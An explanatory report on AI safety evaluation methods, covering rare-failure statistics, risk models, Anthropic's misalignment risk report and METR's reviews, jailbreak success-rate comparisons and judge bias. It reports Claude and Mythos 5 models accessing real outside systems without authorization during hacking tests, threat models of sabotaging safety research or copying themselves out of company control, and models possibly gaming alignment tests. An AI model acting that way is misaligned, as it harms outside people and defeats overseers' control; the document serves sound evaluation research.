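Comparing two models on the same tests can also miss differences between them when failures are rare. Suppose model A fails once in 10,000 prompts on average and model B once in 100,000. In a test of 1,000 prompts, there is about a 90% chance that neither will fail, in which case the evaluator will record a tie even though A fails ten times as often.

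When both models fail very rarely, comparing them can take more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Telling a rate of 1 in 100,000 from a rate of 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million prompts per model if each model answers a separate set, at the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both models answer the same prompts, and the worse model fails wherever the better one does, about 800,000 are enough. At the same significance level, 300,000 prompts without a failure are enough to conclude that a model's rate is below 1 in 100,000. However, a model has to be much safer than that limit to have a good chance of passing this test by answering all 300,000 without a failure. A model with a true rate of 1 in a million would pass about 74% of the time, but one with a rate right at the limit would pass only 5% of the time.

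Company records are far larger than any test suite, but a failure rate taken from them depends heavily on what the evaluator counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It later scanned around 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the four cases and nothing else as serious, a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

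The UK government's AI Security Institute got a very different figure when it tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 1 in 5. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%.

These cases differed in the models, the misconduct and the opportunity to misbehave. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, while many of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything.

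### From test scores to probabilities of harm

Tests can't measure the rarest harms directly, so some researchers calculate their probability with a *quantitative risk model*, which breaks a harm into steps that are easier to judge and assigns a probability to each. Yu and colleagues did much the same for copyright claims. It is hard to find out how an AI model's abilities change the probability of each step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that abilities are "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk" in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

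Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study using Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult challenges that a language model might solve, and asked how likely an attacker with access to such a model would be to complete one step of a cyberattack. For example, an expert who learns that a model can solve a challenge called "Unbreakable" might raise their estimate of the attacker's chance of creating malware by 5%. The researchers found the method promising but in need of improvement.

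Such an estimate can express an AI model's effect as a change in the number of successful attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, and each attempt must pass three steps: getting into a network (a 20% chance), writing working malware (40%) and collecting a ransom (25%). Multiplying the three gives a 2% chance of success, or 20 successful attacks a year. If a model raises the chance of writing working malware from 40% to 45%, the expected number rises to 22.5.

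Suppose the experts could have misjudged each of the other two steps by a factor of two. Without AI there might be as few as 5 successful attacks a year or as many as 80, and the AI model might add anything from about 0.6 to 10. The proportional increase is 12.5% throughout, because the uncertain steps multiply the totals with and without AI by the same amount. Someone deciding whether to release the model still needs to know whether it will add less than one attack a year or about ten. The calculation also assumes that access to AI doesn't lead more people to attempt an attack.

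Expert panels are slow, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explores using a language model in their place. The model first analyses what an AI system would need to be able to do to solve a given benchmark task, then estimates the probability that an attacker with such a system would succeed. The researchers ran four checks:

- whether the model could predict how hard each Cybench task was from its description
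- whether it expected harder tasks to mean more help for attackers
- whether its estimates moved in the right direction when attackers or defenders became stronger
- whether the trends in its estimates resembled those of human experts

These checks are sensible, but they mostly test order and direction. None compares a predicted probability of harm with how often the harm happens, so the estimates could pass all four and still be ten times too high. Researchers could make that comparison for common crimes such as fraud, using police or insurance records. They can't make it for a catastrophe that has never occurred, although they can draw on related history. *The Role of Risk Modeling* describes a 2025 estimate by Righetti that uses historical studies, forecasts and expert judgement to turn capability test results into a probability of bioterrorism and an estimate of the damage.

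### Anthropic's argument that misalignment risk is low

Anthropic's August report shows how a leading developer reaches an absolute risk rating without calculating a probability. The 186-page report covers the models the company had on July 15, 2026, and assesses catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. The first part, which is the most formal, assesses whether a model with wide access inside an organization could tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model could sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

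Anthropic defines the risk as the total harm to be expected after safeguards have done their work. It divides misalignment into what it already knows about and what it might have missed. It divides the second kind again into *pervasive* misalignment, which would show up across a wide range of situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in specific ones. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

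**probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

Most of the report's numbered claims concern one of these factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has observed it but expects little harm from it (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
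| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Much of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be good at reasoning and acting covertly. If a model couldn't hide serious misbehaviour, then the absence of any seen by Anthropic is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that several later claims would also fail if a model could hide such misbehaviour. Claim 7 is that the report's eight routes to catastrophe adequately cover the danger, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low.

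Anthropic concludes from these claims that the risk is very low, but rates it one step higher, as "low", because of increased uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's test when it published the rating.

The second row of the table is the weakest part of the structure. Claim 6 offers only modest reassurance, and Mowshowitz rejects even that, because people are unlikely to have guarded against misalignment that nobody has detected. The rating therefore depends heavily on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

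Anthropic gives four reasons for Claim 3. The first, Claim 3.1, is a comparison of the new models, Mythos 5 and Model 2, with earlier, less capable models that the company trained in similar ways. Anthropic saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in the earlier models and argues in Claim 1 that it would have noticed, so it considers such misalignment unlikely in the new ones. The other three reasons come from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, an examination of how Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of the new models' behaviour.

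Claim 3.1 is a weaker kind of comparison than a paired test because it infers from Anthropic's training methods that the new models resemble the old ones. It also depends on an absolute claim that the old models were free of severe misalignment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, which would make the earlier models a poor guide. Still, a developer has little experience with a new model and a great deal with its predecessors, and it would be odd to ignore that experience.

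Anthropic's earlier Risk Report, of February 2026, also began its misalignment argument with the company's experience of previous models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an outside review of the company's first such report, agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with previous models and partly because the models' abilities were limited.

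### What "low" means

An absolute rating is useful only if readers know what level of risk it refers to. Anthropic gives no numerical range for "low" or "very low". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, and their estimates of the expected harm would differ by a factor of 500. Mowshowitz, who accepts many of the individual claims, says he would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium". Without definitions, it is hard to tell how much of his disagreement with Anthropic is about the danger itself rather than the meaning of the ratings.

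He also finds a problem that doesn't depend on definitions. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so it can't be "very low". Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support a "very low" rating.

The labels can be inconsistent even within a single document. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes the tests the company ran before releasing the model, gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

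If one model's risk rating is unclear, so is the rating of any model judged by comparison with it. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Fable 5, a version of the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties, and the company had already rated Fable 5's alignment risk "very low". Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general rating for misalignment risk to "low". The comparison could have been accurate and still given readers too favourable an idea of the risk from both models.

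### What METR accepted and what it didn't

Two months after the report came out, METR reviewed its misalignment argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as intended.

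The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious objection to an absolute claim, because a rating of "low" is weak evidence of low risk if the company's methods would probably produce the same rating when the risk was moderate. The reviewers also thought, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

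Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

The review gives some support to absolute estimates, since the reviewers reached a usable conclusion about the level of risk while rejecting much of the developer's argument for it. But if a conclusion depends on a model's limited abilities, a developer that relies on it has to show that each new model still lacks the abilities that would make it dangerous.

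In a review published in May, METR (2026) had been more critical of the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models, but METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

### A test that couldn't find the model's limits

To show that a model can't do something, evaluators need an upper bound on its abilities, which they usually get by finding tasks it fails. If a model can't complete a week-long research project under favourable conditions, it presumably can't run a research department. If a model succeeds at the hardest tasks available, evaluators learn only a lower bound on its abilities.

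METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested Mythos 5 before release. To get a quick upper bound, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that involved research and development. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR could not set an upper bound with these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

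Comparison still worked where the absolute measurement had failed. METR could tell that Mythos 5 was generally stronger than the early version of Mythos Preview, and that the improvement was roughly in line with the existing trend. METR took part of its background on earlier models from its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Anthropic also supplied a small amount of evidence that the model was on trend. From this evidence, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

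That judgement is absolute, but the 38 tasks couldn't support it without an estimate of earlier models' capabilities and an assumption that progress had not suddenly accelerated. A ranking of Mythos 5 against Mythos Preview would have been easier to defend, but would not have shown whether Mythos 5 could automate a research project. METR said that a better and more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

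Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet make confident absolute claims about the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She considers the risk hard to bound even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence about the risk. She doesn't propose ranking models instead. Companies publish alignment test scores, but she says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

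## The case for validating the measurement first

Cotra raised the possibility that training could teach a model to game an alignment test. The model's score would then be an equally poor guide to how safe it is and to whether it is safer than another model. Supporters of validation think the same is true of any test if nobody has checked what it measures.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

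Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft make this argument about the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to get around a model's safeguards succeeds. Researchers use this rate to rank models by safety and attack methods by effectiveness.

Suppose one method succeeds on 65% of the requests in a test and another on 40%. A researcher can conclude that the first method is more effective only if the gap would persist on requests outside the test and this success rate is a good measure of effectiveness.

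Chouldechova and colleagues therefore require that the two estimands be comparable and that each score measure its estimand accurately.

They illustrate the need for comparable estimands with a hypothetical medical trial that counts the patients still alive after two years under a new treatment, but after three years under the standard one. Anyone alive after three years was also alive after two, so the comparison favors the new treatment. If 55% of patients survive two years and 40% survive three under either treatment, the new one will appear to have a 15-point advantage even though the two are equally effective.

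An estimand can also be precisely defined but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, but the scores would not measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to state what counts as success, which requests the result should apply to, and what resources the attacker has.

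### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found the equivalent in AI safety research of comparing two-year survival with three-year survival, which no serious medical study would do. In 2023 Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on the same model, reported success rates of 89% for their own and 31% for the other, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

For the first method, they judged one response to each request. For the second, they collected 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, this procedure gave only modestly lower rates than counting a request as a success if any response succeeded. The 89% was therefore, in effect, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

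If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A method that works 1% of the time could thus have a higher reported success rate than one that works 31% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the first method 392 tries as well. The published figures don't show which method would then have had the higher success rate.

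Evaluators can legitimately count failures on a single try or over repeated tries, but the two counts can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose assistant A always gives a harmful answer to 4% of prompts and never to the rest, while assistant B has a 2% chance of giving one each time it answers any prompt. B is safer for people who ask once, because it fails 2% of the time and A fails 4%. But A is safer for people who repeat a prompt three or more times. After 392 tries, A has still failed on only 4% of prompts, while B has failed on nearly all of them. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of user matters before ranking the two.

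The same mismatch can make a whole class of methods look better than it is. In 2024 Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 tries per request, but sent the unaltered requests, their baseline, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to one of those models 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

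Readers often can't spot such mismatches, because many papers don't define their success rate clearly. Chouldechova and colleagues list six quantities that researchers have reported under that name. It is usually impossible to correct the comparison later unless the researchers kept a detailed record of each response.

Coding tests have a harmless version of the problem. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined two benchmarks that rank AI systems on how well they speed up existing software. Eight systems appeared on both, and the benchmarks ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. One benchmark penalizes poor results so heavily that the ten worst of its 498 tasks can carry 59% to 83% of the weight in a system's score. When Chen and colleagues capped the penalty and changed nothing else, six of the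 eight systems changed rank. The phrase "better at speeding up software" doesn't specify how heavily to penalize poor results, and developers might choose differently depending on whether they care more about avoiding disasters or about typical performance.

### Harmful prompts that weren't harmful

Even when two success rates have the same definition, the prompts may not test what the evaluator thinks they test. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, ten for each of 16 categories. The models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of these prompts without any attack, and over 80% in some categories.

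The prompts give reason to doubt that the models are as unsafe as they look. Several in the adult-content category, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, don't appear to violate any reasonable reading of the companies' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues also checked the ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly not violate it in two. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups, without giving the details it would need to do it. Llama 3, a Meta model whose answers Chu and colleagues had published as examples, refused the one prompt where answering would clearly violate the policy.

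Harmless prompts distort estimates of risk and can also distort rankings. Suppose that 100 of a suite's 1,000 prompts are harmless, and that two models each answer 2% of the 900 harmful ones, or 18. If both also answer all the harmless prompts, both will score 11.8%. That is about six times the true rate, but the tie is correct. If one model is more cautious and refuses half the harmless prompts, it will score 6.8% and appear much safer, although it answers just as many harmful prompts and is only less helpful.

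Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Generally cautious models will therefore tend to score higher on a suite with many mislabelled prompts.

Giving both models the same test doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained its new model on a benchmark's questions, perhaps by accident, that model's score will be inflated but its predecessor's won't. A shared judge can also make more mistakes about one model than about the other. Sometimes a valid comparison may even require different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where an evaluator needs one definition of toxicity but separate tests in English and French.

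Comparing one model's scores on different hazards is harder still. A model that fails on 30% of prompts about crime and 10% of prompts about hate speech may be more willing to help with crime, or the crime prompts may be harder to recognize as harmful. The two rates are comparable if both sets of prompts are representative samples of what people send, but most test suites are not built that way.

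### How rarely test builders check

A large review suggests that the habits behind these mistakes are common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The review focused on *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure.

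About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five papers offered a widely accepted definition. The reviewers gave "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their test was valid, and even a suggestion that the test's design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, which means many of the published comparisons lacked the basic calculations that Miller recommends.

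The review has limits as evidence about safety testing. Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the sample left out tests that companies publish without peer review. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. But the review does show that users of a published benchmark can't assume somebody has checked its validity.

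If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks with the same label do this. For capabilities such as reasoning, they tended to agree. For safety concepts they often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by a language model, predicted agreement better than a shared label.

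One widely reported bias score seems to depend largely on how well a model reasons. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, rankings on this test were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A buyer who used it to find the less biased of two models might instead pick the one that reasons better.

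Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. "Bias" may cover several distinct problems, and a model can have one without another. Two valid tests would then disagree because they measure different problems. But a buyer who sees only the label "bias" can't tell which problem a ranking is about. The study compared rankings throughout, so its results give as much reason to doubt unvalidated rankings as unvalidated scores.

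### Claiming less

A meaningful comparison does not require checking scores against a perfect measure of safety, which nobody has. Chouldechova and colleagues say their two conditions are together sufficient for such a comparison, but they describe only comparable estimands as necessary. Scores can be wrong and still be in the right order, like those of the two models that each answered all 100 harmless prompts.

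The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) compare benchmarks to intelligence tests in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. A score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, and a more ambitious conclusion needs more of them. They recommend that researchers state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

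One way to narrow a claim is to restrict it to rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the narrower claim "more modest and better supported". Their main case is image recognition, where models' scores fell sharply on new sets of pictures but their order largely held. They conclude that such a benchmark can track progress in the field even if its scores don't show how often a model will misclassify pictures elsewhere.

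Rankings also benefit from the cancelling of shared errors, as comparisons do in life-cycle assessment. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. They define reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems. In simplified form,

**reliability of a ranking = S/(S + D)**

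**reliability of a score = S/(S + D + C)**

where S is the variance due to real differences, D is the variance from test conditions that favour some systems over others, and C is the variance from conditions that raise or lower every system's score alike, such as an unusually hard set of tasks. Because C can't be negative, a score can never be more reliable than the ranking. If S is 9, D is 1 and C is 20, the ranking has a reliability of 0.9 and the score only 0.3. Scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues analysed in this way, and on several their reliability was close to zero.

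C drops out of the ranking only if all the systems face the same conditions, which is one reason evaluators need comparable estimands even for a modest claim. They also have to specify whether they are ranking models or agents, which consist of a model and a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. On the same nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was at least 0.94 for agents but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.1, because most of the uncertainty came from testing so few scaffolds.

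Reliability in this sense means consistency, so a bias test that really measures reasoning could produce a highly reliable ranking of the wrong thing. A theorem in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) comes closer to validity, because it compares the gap between two models on a test with the gap on the tasks that matter:

**|gap on the test − gap on the target tasks| ≤ L × W**

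Here L is the most that the gap can change per unit of task difficulty, and W measures how far the test's mix of difficulties is from the target's. If the true gap is larger than L × W, the test must put the models in the right order. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1, L is 10 percentage points and W is 0.15. The test can then misstate the gap by at most 1.5 points, so it will rank the models correctly if the true gap is 2 points. If W is 0.3, the error could be 3 points and the test could reverse the order. The theorem shows how an imperfect test can still rank models correctly, but evaluators can't apply it without some idea of how the test differs from real use, and finding that out is part of validation.

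### What the modest claim gives up

A ranking still can't show whether a model is safe enough. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that someone comparing two answers can record that one is better but may have no way to record that both are bad. Hardy and colleagues add that an unusually easy set of tasks could put every model on the safe side of a limit without changing the ranking.

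The philosophical reply also doesn't exempt rankings from validation. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the same assumptions for claims about ranks as for claims about error rates. For instance, developers must not have tuned their models to the test questions, and the questions must represent the task. But the evidence for some of these assumptions may be good enough for a ranking when it isn't good enough for a score.

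Acting on a ranking requires further justification. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish interpreting a score from using it to make a decision, and a decision rule has to reflect the benefits and drawbacks of each option, treat different groups fairly and avoid harmful side effects. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make a similar point about hiring software. A program may accurately predict how long employees stay in a job, but that does not show that applicants who are likely to leave lack diligence or that the employer should reject them. They would require an institution to state the exact claim it relies on and to narrow or withdraw it if the evidence does not support it.

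A narrower claim can still be about absolute performance rather than ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka's other main example is a 2017 contest in which 160 teams used survey data to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model for school grades scored 0.19. When researchers redrew the test sample at random, a different model came first more than half the time. They couldn't be sure which model was best, but they could be confident that all of them predicted poorly on data like these. Similarly, an AI evaluator who found that every available model gave dangerous instructions on about half of a well-chosen set of prompts would be unable to name the safest model but would have good reason to think that none of them was safe.

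## Which errors cancel when two models share a test and a judge

Supporters of comparative evaluation expect errors to cancel when both models take the same test. Simple algebra shows when a judge's errors cancel and how much they can distort the comparison when they don't.

### What one judge does to two scores

A judge can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable response. Its *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses it flags wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score of a model with a true failure rate of a:

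**expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)**

The first term is the real failures that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. If the TPR and FPR are the same for both models, subtracting one score from the other gives

**score of A − score of B = (TPR − FPR) × (true rate of A − true rate of B)**

Suppose the judge catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. Assistant A's true failure rate is 4%, and assistant B's is 2%. Out of 1,000 responses from each, the judge flags 32 real failures and 48 acceptable responses for A, and 16 real failures and 49 acceptable responses for B.

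| | True rate | Score, same judge for both | Score, judge harsher on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| B | 2% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| A minus B | 2 points | 1.5 points | −1.4 points |
| A divided by B | 2 | 1.23 | 0.85 |

In the middle column, A's score is twice its true rate and B's is more than three times its true rate, so both are poor absolute estimates. But they rank the models correctly, and the gap between them is only a quarter smaller than the true gap. The ratio is less accurate than the gap because the judge added nearly the same number of false alarms to both totals. With B as the reference model, AILuminate's ratio-based scale would rate A "Good" instead of the correct "Fair".

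In the last column, the judge wrongly flags 8% of B's acceptable responses but still only 5% of A's. B then scores 9.4% and looks worse than A. An FPR of about 6.5% for B would be enough to produce a tie. Differences in missed failures have much less effect. For these alone to produce a tie, the judge would have to catch only 42.5% of A's failures while still catching 80% of B's. When models rarely fail, nearly all their responses are acceptable, so a small change in the FPR can move the score more than a large change in the TPR.

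Errors that cancel on average still add noise. With a perfect judge, about 580 shared prompts were enough to detect the two-point gap. With this judge, the evaluator would need about 4,100, assuming the judge's mistakes about the two assistants' answers are unrelated.

### What survives each kind of error

The same reasoning applies to errors that come from the test rather than the judge.

| Error | Order | Difference | Ratio |
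|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount to every score | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Multiplies every score by the same factor | Correct | Wrong by that factor | Correct |
| Does both | Correct | Wrong by the factor | Wrong |
| Stretches or squeezes the scale but keeps the order | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Affects one model more than the other | May be wrong | Wrong | Usually wrong |

A judge that misses a fifth of all failures but never raises a false alarm multiplies every score by 0.8. A and B would score 3.2% and 1.6%, and the ratio would still be 2. The judge in the worked example both misses failures and raises false alarms, so it multiplies the true rate by 0.75 and adds 5 points. This changes the ratio between scores but preserves the ratio between gaps. If a third assistant, C, had a true rate of 1%, it would score 5.75%, and the gap between A and B would still be twice the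 gap between B and C. All of this requires the TPR to be higher than the FPR, because a judge that flagged acceptable responses at a higher rate than real failures would reverse every ranking.

Counting a prompt as failed if any of ten answers fails stretches the scale. If each assistant's chance of failing is the same on every prompt, A's failure rate rises from 4% to 33.5% and B's from 2% to 18.3%. A still fails more often, but the gap grows from 2 points to about 15, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.8.

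An error that affects one model more than the other doesn't always reverse their order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a simple guarantee that, with enough data, a ranking is correct if the bias in every score is less than half the smallest true gap between models. For A and B, the bias would have to be less than one point. A ranking can still be correct without meeting this condition. The judge in the example overstated A's rate by 4 points and B's by 4.5, but ranked them correctly because the two errors were nearly equal.

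### Equal accuracy isn't equal treatment

Evaluators often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. A judge can have the same agreement rate on two models but make different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The measured success rates, however, are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of successful attacks (the TPR) and 16% of failed ones (the FPR) on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. Because the judge is more likely to flag the second system's responses, that system looks 14 points worse even though the two are equally safe.

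Dorner and colleagues calculate how often a judge must agree with the truth to guarantee that it ranks two models correctly. If the judge agrees with the truth on a share r of each model's responses, each score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The two scores could err in opposite directions, so agreement alone guarantees the correct order only when the true gap is more than 2(1 − r), which is 10 points at 95% agreement. To guarantee the order of A and B, the judge would need to be right more than 99% of the time about each of them.

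Those are worst cases, but Dorner and colleagues also describe a more likely way for a judge to reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions using its own answers, of which 80 are correct. One model gets those 80 right and 5 more, and a better model gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as wrong, so it gives the first model 95% and the better one 85%. When Llama 3 70B marked ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its own answers were 79% correct and it ranked the models far out of order. The same could happen in a safety test if the models are better than the judge at telling which dangerous instructions would work.

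Researchers have found uneven judging in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of behaving safely that two judges often misclassified as harmful. The judges rarely made this error with other models. Another study found lower attack success rates when the tested model wrote longer responses, possibly because the judge's error rates vary with length. Uneven judging can also inflate the measured success of some attack methods. For example, some methods add gibberish to a request, which may produce confused replies that common judges count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, which they say researchers rarely do.

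### Judges that prefer their own answers

A language model acting as the judge may also be one of the models being compared, or closely related to one. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than they deserve.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models on tasks with criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a test that code must pass. They measured how often a judge passed an answer that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding tasks, most judges scored significantly above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as other models'. The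 ratio can be this large partly because such an accurate judge makes few mistakes about any model's answers. On the instruction-following tasks, all but one judge scored above 1, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

Pombal and colleagues also looked at medical conversations, where no program can check the criteria, and compared each judge with the majority vote of five. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points, which could change its rank among leading models. But two of Meta's Llama models rated their own answers more harshly than others'. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the ratings other judges gave those answers. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction to every model that judges itself.

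In a safety test, a judge that misses more of its own failures than of another model's has a lower TPR for itself. If B were the judge and caught only half of its own failures but 80% of A's, B's score would fall from 6.5% to 5.9%. The change is small because B seldom fails. If both models truly failed half the time, the same gap in TPR would give B an unearned 15-point lead.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because the answers were better. The harmful preference remained mainly where the judge did the task badly itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues added a control by taking questions the judge had got wrong and replacing its answer with an equally wrong one from another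 model. If the judge favoured the substitute just as much, it was confused by the question rather than partial to itself. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answer to a right one about 35% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that remained after subtracting its preference for other models' wrong answers. Of the earlier findings they rechecked, 51% stayed statistically significant.

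If a judge is equally likely to accept any model's wrong answer to a hard question, its errors largely cancel in a comparison of two models that fail on the same questions. If only one of the models fails on them, the judge will still understate the other's lead, because it gives credit for the wrong answers.

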